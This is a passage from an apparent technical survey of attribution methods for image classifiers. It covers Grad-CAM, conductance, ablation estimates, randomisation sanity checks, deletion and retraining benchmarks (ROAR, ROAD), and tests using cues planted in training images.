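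In some networks, the score is a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's channels, each averaged over all positions. The gradient for each channel is then the same at every position, and αₖ equals the network's weight for channel k up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM is exact for these networks and an approximation for others.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation produces almost the same map for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlights the animal that matches the class. On the ImageNet task of drawing a box around the object, Grad-CAM with a VGG-16 had a top-1 error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM's map is coarse (14 × 14 for VGG-16), so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply it by the guided backpropagation map to show details such as a cat's stripes. The combined map also has the faults of guided backpropagation.

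Because Grad-CAM averages a unit's gradient over the image, it can leave the unit out of its map. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on the left half of the image, where the gradient is 1, and 0 on the right half, where the gradient is −1. The average gradient is zero, so the unit adds nothing to the map. LayerCAM, a later method, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position before adding up the units, so this unit contributes 4 on the left.

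### What each map is supposed to mean

| Method | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A tiny change here would change the score a lot |
| Gradient times input | This pixel's share of the score, if the score were linear |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | This pixel's share of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's |
| LRP | This pixel's share of the score after division layer by layer |
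| SmoothGrad | The score is sensitive to this pixel in many noisy copies of the image |
| Deconvolution | This is part of the pattern that excited the chosen unit |
| Guided backpropagation | This pixel supports the output through active units and positive derivatives only |
| Grad-CAM | Units that tend to raise the score are active in this region |

Users can also ask different questions about a prediction. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "Why dog?". Fur may be good evidence that the picture shows a dog, but it doesn't help tell two furry breeds apart.

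The choice of output can express some of these differences. Taking the gradient of S(husky) − S(shih-tzu) gives the difference between the two classes' gradients, so a pixel that raises both scores equally cancels out. Using the logarithm of the softmax probability makes a similar comparison with all classes at once:

∂ log P(c)/∂xᵢ = ∂S(c)/∂xᵢ − Σₖ P(k) · ∂S(k)/∂xᵢ

Taking the gradient of a class's probability instead of its raw score subtracts the average gradient of all the class scores, weighted by their probabilities. A map of the probability is therefore already a contrastive explanation, unlike a map of the raw score.

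### From pixels to a unit, and from a unit to the score

A unit's activation, or any other quantity with a derivative, can take the place of the class score. The resulting map shows which pixels drive the unit in this image. Since a convolutional unit produces an activation map, the researcher must first reduce it to one number, such as its highest value or its sum. If they use the highest value, every pixel outside the receptive field of the position where it occurs has a gradient of zero. If they use the sum, a faint response across the whole background can outweigh one strong response. Neither map shows whether the network uses the unit.

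For that, the class score must remain the output, and the units take the place of the pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, compared four ways of scoring units:

- The *activation* itself. It has no sign after a ReLU, so it can't distinguish a unit that supports the class from one that opposes it.
- *Activation times gradient*, the equivalent of gradient times input.
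- *Internal influence*, the average gradient of the score with respect to the unit as the image changes from the baseline to the input.
- *Conductance*, their own proposal, which multiplies this gradient at every step by the change in the unit.

Let a(α) be the unit's activation at a point α on the path. Then

internal influence = ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂a dα

conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂S/∂a) · (da/dα) dα

If a unit supports a class and is active on the black baseline but inactive on the photograph, its internal influence is positive because the gradient is positive. Its conductance is negative because the loss of activity lowers the class score.

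The conductances of all units in a layer add up to S(x) − S(x′), so the method is complete at every layer. However, a unit's conductance depends on when it becomes active along the path. If a and b in the toy network rise together as the picture fades in, each gets 0.5. If a reaches 1 before b starts to rise, a gets 1 and b gets 0, even though they are interchangeable in the formula for y and end at the same value. Differences in conductance between redundant units may therefore depend more on how the picture is faded in than on the photograph itself.

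Dhamdhere and colleagues originally wrote conductance as a sum over all pixels, which was so slow to compute that they tested only 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to reduce this sum to the formula above. A program can therefore record the unit's activation at each step, multiply each change in activation by the gradient at that point and add up the products.

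Some methods combine both directions and show where in the image a unit contributed to a class score. Conductance can do this when computed for each pixel separately. In GoogLeNet, one early unit with high conductance for several photographs of different classes highlighted glare, and a later one highlighted red regions. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, does the same with LRP. It propagates relevance from the class score down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every unit there except the chosen one to zero, and continues to the pixels. The resulting map leaves out places where the unit was active without contributing to the class. Readers still need a label or example images to tell what the unit detects.

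### Estimating an ablation with activation times gradient

Activation times gradient has a second use, as a cheap prediction of what would happen if someone switched the unit off. Write the score as a function S(a) of one unit's activation, with everything else in its layer fixed. The linear approximation around the current value a, applied to the point 0, is

S(0) ≈ S(a) + (0 − a) · S′(a)

Rearranged, this gives the drop in the score:

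S(a) − S(0) ≈ a · S′(a)

For a convolutional unit k, the estimated drop in S from setting the unit to zero is the sum of Aₖ(i, j) · ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions. If the ablation instead replaces the activation with another value r, such as the unit's average, the first factor becomes Aₖ(i, j) − r. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every unit in the network. Measuring the drops directly takes a separate forward pass for each unit, or 5,484 passes per image for the units Dhamdhere and colleagues studied in GoogLeNet.

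The exact drop is

S(a) − S(0) = a · ∫₀¹ S′(ta) dt

The estimate replaces the average gradient between 0 and a with the gradient at a. It is exact if the score is linear over that range, but it can be far off if a ReLU switches on or off within it. In the earlier example of ReLU(x − 10), lowering the input from 11 to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0, but the estimated drop is 11.

The toy network shows how it can fail in the other direction.

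| a | b | Estimate for removing a | Real drop without a | Real drop without both | Integrated Gradients for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, nothing is saturated and all the numbers match. In the second, the score is saturated at the current point but not after removing a, so the estimate misses the drop. In the third, the estimate is correct for each unit, but adding the two estimates gives 0 for removing both, which eliminates the whole score. Integrated Gradients gives the correct total but the wrong drop for removing a alone. No single number per unit can match the separate drops of 0 and also, when added, the joint drop of 1.

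Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well the four measures predict the effect of ablating a unit. For each measure and each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they switched off the ten highest-ranked units in GoogLeNet one at a time and correlated the drop in the class score with the measure.

| Measure | Correlation with the drop |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 |
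| Activation | 0.07 |

They warn that removing units one at a time artificially favours activation times gradient, because it is much like measuring a gradient with large steps. That is a fair objection to using the test to decide which units are important in general. But it is the right test for predicting only the effects of single ablations, and a correlation of 0.92 is very good for an estimate that takes so little compute. The near-zero correlation for activation is a reason not to assume that the most active units matter most.

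Conductance does better at some other tasks. Switching off the units with the highest conductance changed the predicted class after 3.7 units on average, whereas switching off the ten with the highest internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 photographs. Dhamdhere and colleagues also used each measure to choose a few units typical of a class, then trained a small classifier on them to separate five classes. With five units, accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient. With twenty, it was 88% and 84%. Each set of five classes had only about 100 test images, so I wouldn't rely on the smaller difference.

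Completeness guarantees that a group's summed attributions match the effect of removing it only when the group is the whole layer. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested smaller groups in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of values in a layer that differed most from the baseline, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the attributions. In the second convolutional layer, the average error, on the scale of the network's raw outputs, was about 256 for conductance and 255 for the gradient times the difference from the baseline. DeepLIFT with its default rules had an error of 146 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance with ten steps. The study covers one small network, and the researchers caution that saturation would usually affect the simple gradient method more than it did here.

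### Two developments from 2026

Saturation is a problem because a silent ReLU blocks the backward signal. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, get round this by rewriting a trained network, without retraining it, as the difference of two networks that have no negative weights. The rewriting relies on the identity

ReLU(p − n) = max(p, n) − n

When n is larger than p, the ReLU outputs zero and the sizes of p and n are lost. The two new networks keep them. The toy network becomes

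y = (1 + a + b) − max(1, a + b)

At a = b = 1, the gradient with respect to a is 1 in both parts. These gradients cancel in the original network, so its gradient is 0, but examining the parts separately shows that a is involved. In deep networks, the numbers in the two parts grow enormous, so most of the work went into keeping them manageable.

Zimmermann and Loho then computed maps similar to LayerCAM from the separate parts of a VGG-16. In the best setting, the highest point of the map fell on the object in 94% of cases, compared with 89% for the best older method they tried. But on a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures the effect on the output, that setting scored 1.59, about the same as a random map (1.585). A setting at another layer scored 2.40, slightly below ordinary LayerCAM at 2.47. The rewriting recovers information that the gradient loses, but no single setting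 was best at both tasks.

A larger change is to do without gradients. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, object that gradient maps don't directly measure the causal effect of a region on the output. Their method, TRACE, divides an image into about 64 regions and looks for the k regions that best preserve the class score when a baseline image replaces everything else. In each round, it tries many random sets of k regions, keeps the best sets, and makes their regions more likely to be picked in the next round. This requires only forward passes, so it also works on models whose weights are secret. Gu and colleagues report the best results so far on tests that add or remove regions, for a ResNet-101 and two versions of CLIP.

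The search optimises nearly the same quantity that these tests measure, so its success on them is partly guaranteed. It still needs a baseline image to fill the hidden regions. If the two wheel units of the toy network were regions and k were 1, the search would return either a or b with a perfect score of 1, without showing that the other would have done just as well. Even so, when a single explanation matters and there is time for many forward passes, trying the masks directly seems better than inferring their effect from a gradient. Gradients remain the practical choice for scanning thousands of images or units.

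## Tests of whether an attribution map depends on the trained model

A map that highlights the dog in a photograph may not depend on what the network has learned, because a method that only traced outlines would produce much the same picture. One can test this by destroying what the network has learned and computing the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't have depended much on training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

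### Random weights and shuffled classes

The weight test starts from a trained network's map for an image. It replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map, then does the same to each layer below in turn until no trained weights are left. A variant randomises only one layer and leaves the others trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.

The other test assigns the training images to classes at random and trains a new network on them. There is no longer a pattern to learn, so the network has to memorise the class of each image. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network got more than 95% of the training images right, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its attribution maps with those of a network trained on the correct classes.

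The weight test used Inception v3, which was randomised in 17 blocks, and two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. The small networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). The shuffling test used only these small networks.

The team compared the maps using four measures. The first two were versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels. One used the signed attributions and the other their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. When the team compared real maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

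### Which maps changed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. In the weight test, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM) barely changed, whichever layers were random. The team also tried guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from one with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. With shuffled classes, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still highlighted most of the digit.

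Whether Grad-CAM passes depends on the similarity measure, because by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so the claim that guided backpropagation ignores every layer is too strong.

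A bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the signed maps and those from the trained network fell to about zero almost at once. Multiplication by the input explains both results. Suppose a digit consists of four pixels of value 1 on a background of zeros, and the gradients at these pixels are 1, 1, −1, −1 in the trained network and 1, −1, 1, −1 in the random one. In both networks, the attribution is zero at every background pixel and equals the gradient at each digit pixel. The correlation between the two signed maps is zero, but their absolute values are identical and show the digit.

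On Inception v3, the signed correlations for both methods fell just as the plain gradient's did. The signs carry meaning, so it seems fair to count this result as a pass. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly made this point for Integrated Gradients in 2018. But someone who looks only at brightness could still mistake a map from a random network for an explanation.

### The comparison with an edge detector

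An edge detector marks the places where an image changes sharply. It needs no network or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output closely resembles some attribution maps, especially those of the two guided methods. The marked edges often outline the object, so a viewer who expects an explanation will tend to see one in them. When the team blanked out everything except the edges in an image, the guided methods' maps looked much the same as before.

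Convolution itself produces some of this effect. The filter 1, 0, −1 from the beginning gave 0, 9, 9, 0 on the row 9, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0. If the network's output is the sum of these values after the ReLU, its gradient with respect to the six pixels is 0, 1, 1, −1, −1, 0. The gradient is non-zero only around the edge, although nobody trained the filter for any task. Adebayo and colleagues showed that, in general, a pixel's gradient in a network with one 3 × 3 filter depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is constant in a uniform region and changes at an edge.

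### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) analyses a network with random weights, one convolutional layer and an output layer. It proves that with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whatever the class.

To see why, suppose a patch has two pixels, (1, 0), and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a weight of +1 to the class score and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch, so only their ReLUs are active.

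| Method | Filters it adds up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | active ones, times +1 or −1 | (0, 0) |
| Deconvolution | all those with weight +1 | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | active ones with weight +1 | (2, 0) |

Every active filter points partly towards the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive multiples of these filters, so their common direction remains and the rest cancels, leaving twice the original patch. In a larger random network the cancellation is imperfect, and the other two methods produce noise. For filters covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to recover the image with an error below 0.1.

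Small filters are essential. In experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. Max pooling also makes deconvolution behave like guided backpropagation. The pooling layer usually selects a position where the unit was active, so recording that position substitutes for the missing forward ReLU.

Training makes the recovery partial because trained filters ignore some patches. First-layer filters, for example, mostly respond to edges, so flat areas disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the rest random. The map kept losing background until the trained part reached the first layer of the last convolutional block. After that, the map hardly changed, even when the fully connected layers received their trained weights. A guided map therefore contains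 information about the trained convolutional filters but very little about the layers that turn their output into a class.

They also slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same.

### How other backward rules lose the later layers

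Sixt and colleagues found a similar failure in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. One popular rule divides a unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions, so each step down multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative numbers. Suppose two units with relevance p and q pass 0.75p + 0.25q and 0.25p + 0.75q to two units below. The example below starts with all the relevance on one unit or the other, as if explaining two different classes.

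| Layers passed | Relevance starts on unit 1 | Relevance starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.516, 0.484 | 0.484, 0.516 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

After ten layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. Sixt and colleagues proved that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under fairly mild conditions. The final map then has a fixed pattern, and the last layers can only change its overall strength or sign. Negative entries in the matrices can prevent this convergence. For instance, a step that turns (p, q) into (p − q, p + q) keeps the two starting points at right angles through any number of layers.

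On VGG-16, the affected methods gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random class, with an SSIM close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly the same.

Of the modified backward passes tested, only DeepLIFT passed. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and without this mixing DeepLIFT failed too. The basic LRP rule also avoids this failure, since it amounts to gradient times input. A common compromise uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers and a modified rule below them. In VGG-16, this let the later layers make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but not pick out different details within a region.

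Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the problem because standard test images contain a single object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the correct object.

### Does the task decide the verdict?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that images like those in MNIST also distort the tests. Because an MNIST image contains only a digit, the map of a random network may highlight the digit, just as a correct map of a trained network should. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the attribution method works perfectly.

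Some tests use tasks in which training should move the relevant region. In one, some digits had their bottom half deleted, and a network was trained to recognise the incomplete ones. Its guided backpropagation maps for intact digits differed clearly from those of a random network. Another task used composite images, each with one photograph from a group of five ImageNet classes and one from a second group. The correct answer was always the class from the first group. When a ResNet-18 trained on this task was shown an espresso next to a baboon, its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random ResNet-18, and from one trained only on ordinary ImageNet, covered both pictures.

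Yona and Greenfeld present these results as example maps without similarity scores, but the results are good evidence that guided backpropagation can reflect training. They are also compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory, because a network trained to ignore baboons may well have filters that drop baboon patches. The new tasks do not test whether the map changes with the class when the network stays the same, and guided backpropagation fails that test.

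The result of the weight test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three networks that find and classify objects in a scene. They scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether a random network's map still traced edges, and gave higher totals to maps that were more sensitive to the weights.

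| Network | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on this model the method reduces to the plain gradient. The scores are rough because they summarise 15 detections, but they make it hard to treat passing or failing the test as a fixed property of a method.

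### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from the fact that two tests rank attribution methods differently. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly on the weight-randomization test, but they beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on a test that blurs the highest-ranked regions and measures the drop in the prediction.

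Part of their explanation is that the similarity measure, SSIM, depends on the covariance between two maps, which is about zero for unrelated noise. A procedure that ignored the network and drew fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect result on the test. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which lowers their SSIM whether or not they are informative. Regular patterns can have the opposite effect. In Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard that kept SSIM high even though the pattern had shifted across the image.

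The other part concerns the order of randomisation. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output, however random the upper layers are. A faithful map must leave it dark both before and after. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit in the first random layer receives equally many strong and weak inputs, the strong ones ten times as large, through random weights centred on zero. If the strong inputs together raise the unit's value, the chance that the weak ones raise it at least as much is, by Binder and colleagues' formula,

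arctan(1/10) / π ≈ 0.03

With a hundred times as many weak inputs as strong ones, the chance rises to 0.25, so the protection isn't absolute.

ResNets complicate these tests further because their skip connections carry activations past the randomised weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The network was still doing much the same thing, so a faithful map should also have changed little.

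They conclude that the weight test can detect whether randomisation has any effect on a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. This is a convincing argument against treating the lowest similarity as the best score. It is a much weaker defence of maps that stay the same when the target class changes, because that comparison uses the trained network without randomisation.

### The test in recent papers

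Recent papers agree that guided backpropagation fails these tests but disagree about what the failure means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, lists it as the standard example of what can go wrong when a method modifies the backward pass. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that these maps hardly change when the weights are random, but argues that they represent the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each input. If so, users were wrong to treat a pixel's brightness as its importance.

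Guided backpropagation also remains competitive on other tests. It was the best of the older methods in Zimmermann and Loho's test of whether a map's highest point falls on the object, nine percentage points ahead of Integrated Gradients on VGG-16. But most of the photographs show one main object, so a map that copies only the parts of the image the filters respond to could score well without depending on the class.

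Whether a method needs to pass these tests depends on its use. Debugging a trained network, comparing two networks or finding out why a photograph got one class instead of another requires a map that changes with the weights responsible. A map that ignores the output layer could still be used just to see which patterns reach the middle layers. Sixt and colleagues suggest that such a map may be good enough for brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, because local, low-level features already predict the disease.

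Passing a randomisation test is never enough by itself, because a map of freshly drawn noise would also pass. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise plant diseases. When they randomised its output layers and last convolutional stage, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. They took this as confirmation that the highlighted regions depended on the learned weights, which is reasonable, although the randomised stage computes the activations that Grad-CAM displays.

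The same maps did poorly when Mandal and colleagues deleted pixels in order of attribution. The average predicted probability during deletion was 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.225 for a random order, so deleting the highest-attribution pixels first lowered the prediction less than deleting pixels at random. In the reverse test, which restores pixels to a blurred image, Grad-CAM did slightly better than chance, with 0.932 against 0.902. Mandal and colleagues attribute the deletion result to leaves that fill most of the frame and show signs of disease all over, so plenty of evidence remains after the map's brightest region is deleted.

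## Tests and theorems on whether attribution finds what the model uses

An attribution map can depend on the trained weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The deletion test that Grad-CAM failed on plant leaves checks for this error more directly than randomisation does.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes regions of an image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the class after each step. Suppose an image has four regions. Removing them in one map's order takes the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, while another map's order takes it from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. If the horizontal axis is the fraction of regions removed, the areas under the two curves are 0.30 and 0.61. The first map is better because its smaller area shows that the network needed the regions the map ranked highest. An insertion test starts from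 a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, so a larger area is better. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues popularised both curves in 2018.

The tester can't remove pixels without putting something in their place, such as grey, and the network was not trained on photographs with grey holes. The probability may fall because of the holes themselves, even if the pixels underneath were irrelevant.

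Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53% on damaged test photographs. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because the damaged images were so unlike those it was trained on.

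### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned this procedure into a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). For each attribution method, they computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained five new ResNet-50s on each modified dataset. A better map should produce a larger drop in accuracy. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random and in the order given by a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

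The tests used ImageNet, photographs of food and photographs of birds. On all three collections, removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing the same number at random. None of these methods beat the Sobel filter. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 noisy maps, was no improvement. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the 15 maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

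A method can do worse than random because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar. If the top-ranked pixels are scattered, a retrained network can recover most of the missing information from the pixels next to them. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, which leaves no such neighbours, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. Ranking strongly negative pixels last may also have worsened the results, by treating evidence against a class as unimportant. When Hooker and colleagues squared the basic maps without averaging, which moves those pixels to the top of the ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random.

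A map's ROAR score depends partly on its shape. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method, possibly because its maps are smoother. Blurring the maps from the paper's method raised them to about Grad-CAM's level, although blurring adds no information about the network.

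### A retrained network is a different network

ROAR also measures the accuracy of retrained networks, whereas the maps came from the original one. Let z be the quantity to predict and n random noise, and let a network receive three inputs: x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n − z and x₃ = n. The original network computes z as x₁ − x₃. Replacing x₃ with its average of 0 leaves z + n, so the predictions get worse. A network retrained without x₃ can still compute z as (x₁ − x₂)/2, so its accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would rate x₃ as unimportant, although the original network relied on it.

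Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the model. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too, but if it doesn't, other inputs may just carry the same information. They checked the benchmark on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative about the answer, using a ranking that put these four last. Removing inputs in this order quickly ruined accuracy without retraining, but with retraining accuracy held until the 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

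"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" counts the rapid drop in accuracy as an error of the test without retraining, but the drop may be partly correct. All 16 inputs in this dataset share a noise term, so the original least-squares model depended on the uninformative inputs to subtract that noise, much as the network above used x₃. ROAR is thus a good test of how much information the remaining pixels hold for a new network, but a poorer test of which pixels an existing network uses.

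### Information in the shape of the holes

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that ROAR can penalise a good map in another way. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the object's side. A retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the perfect map a bad score.

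This leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images using only black-and-white masks that showed which pixels an attribution method had selected. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images.

They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. If x′ is the image after removal, M the mask and C the class, then

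I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side largely determines the accuracy of the retrained network. The test is meant to measure I(x′; C | M), the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. I(M; C) is the class information in the mask itself, and I(M; C | x′) is the class information the mask adds once x′ is known. When one flat colour fills every hole, anyone can recover the mask from the image, so I(M; C | x′) is zero and all of I(M; C) is added to the left side.

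Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

This improved the agreement between different versions of the test. Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the most important or the least important pixels are removed first. After retraining, the rank correlation between these two orders was −0.01 with a flat colour and 0.61 with the new filling. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which reduces the time for evaluating one method from about 65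 minutes to 33 seconds. This also removes the objection that the test evaluates a different network, because ROAD uses the original one.

The new filling also changed how the methods ranked. With a flat colour, Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad was the worst of four related methods in one removal order and the best in the other. With the new filling, it was the best in both. But different versions of a test can agree because they share a bias, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD persistently favour blurry maps.

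### How design choices change the verdict

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran deletion tests on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. The tests removed patches in four ways. Masking the attention removes a patch from the computation entirely, so nothing has to replace it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

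| Order of removal | Black | Scan's lowest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies activations by gradients at each position, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention with gradients across layers. HiResCAM looks no better than a random order when tested with black patches, but is clearly better when tested with attention masking. The black value was far outside the range of the scans, so black patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. The two leading methods change order between columns, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the change is weak evidence of a real difference.

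Comparisons also depend on whether a map is specific to one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three possible diagnoses, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients, which may explain some of the rise. Two attention-based methods that do not use the class scored 0.407 and 0.413. A benchmark that compares ordinary Grad-CAM with such methods therefore partly measures the advantage of using class information. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, and the ranking could differ for a more accurate network.

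### Planted cues

In a removal test, nobody knows what the correct map is, so some researchers plant a cue in the training images and check whether the maps highlight it.

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, trained small networks to tell cats from cars using 300 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. For one network, he put a white 5 × 5 pixel square in the top-left corner of every car photograph. This network got 98.0% of marked test images right but only 63.0% of unmarked ones, so it relied on the square. A network trained without the square got 83.5% of marked images and 86.5% of unmarked ones right. He then counted how often the highest point of a map fell inside the corner.

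| Network | Test images | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | marked | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | marked | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square | unmarked | 56% | 92% |

The corner covers 25 of 1,024 pixels, so a randomly placed peak would fall there about 2% of the time. Both methods therefore detect the shortcut very well when the square is visible, and neither falsely detects it in the other network.

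The last row is harder to interpret. Birchfield counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour, because the network still relies on that corner when the square is missing. A high plain gradient there makes sense, since painting the corner white would change the score. But a user who saw Grad-CAM highlight a patch of road or sky could not tell that the score depended on whether a white square was there, and might conclude that the road or sky was the evidence. The experiment is also a small demonstration, in a textbook written mostly by an AI model.

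A network trained this way may still use the cats and cars themselves, so a peak outside the corner isn't necessarily wrong. In 2022, Yilun Zhou and colleagues removed this ambiguity by reassigning the classes at random, so that nothing in the original images predicted them, then altering the images according to the new classes. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a network gets 95% of new images right. It can only guess when it ignores the alteration, and guessing is right half the time, so it must use the alteration on at least 90% of the images. A good saliency map should show that the network uses the alteration. The team found several deficiencies in the maps they tested, and recommended testing new attribution methods this way before anyone relies on them.

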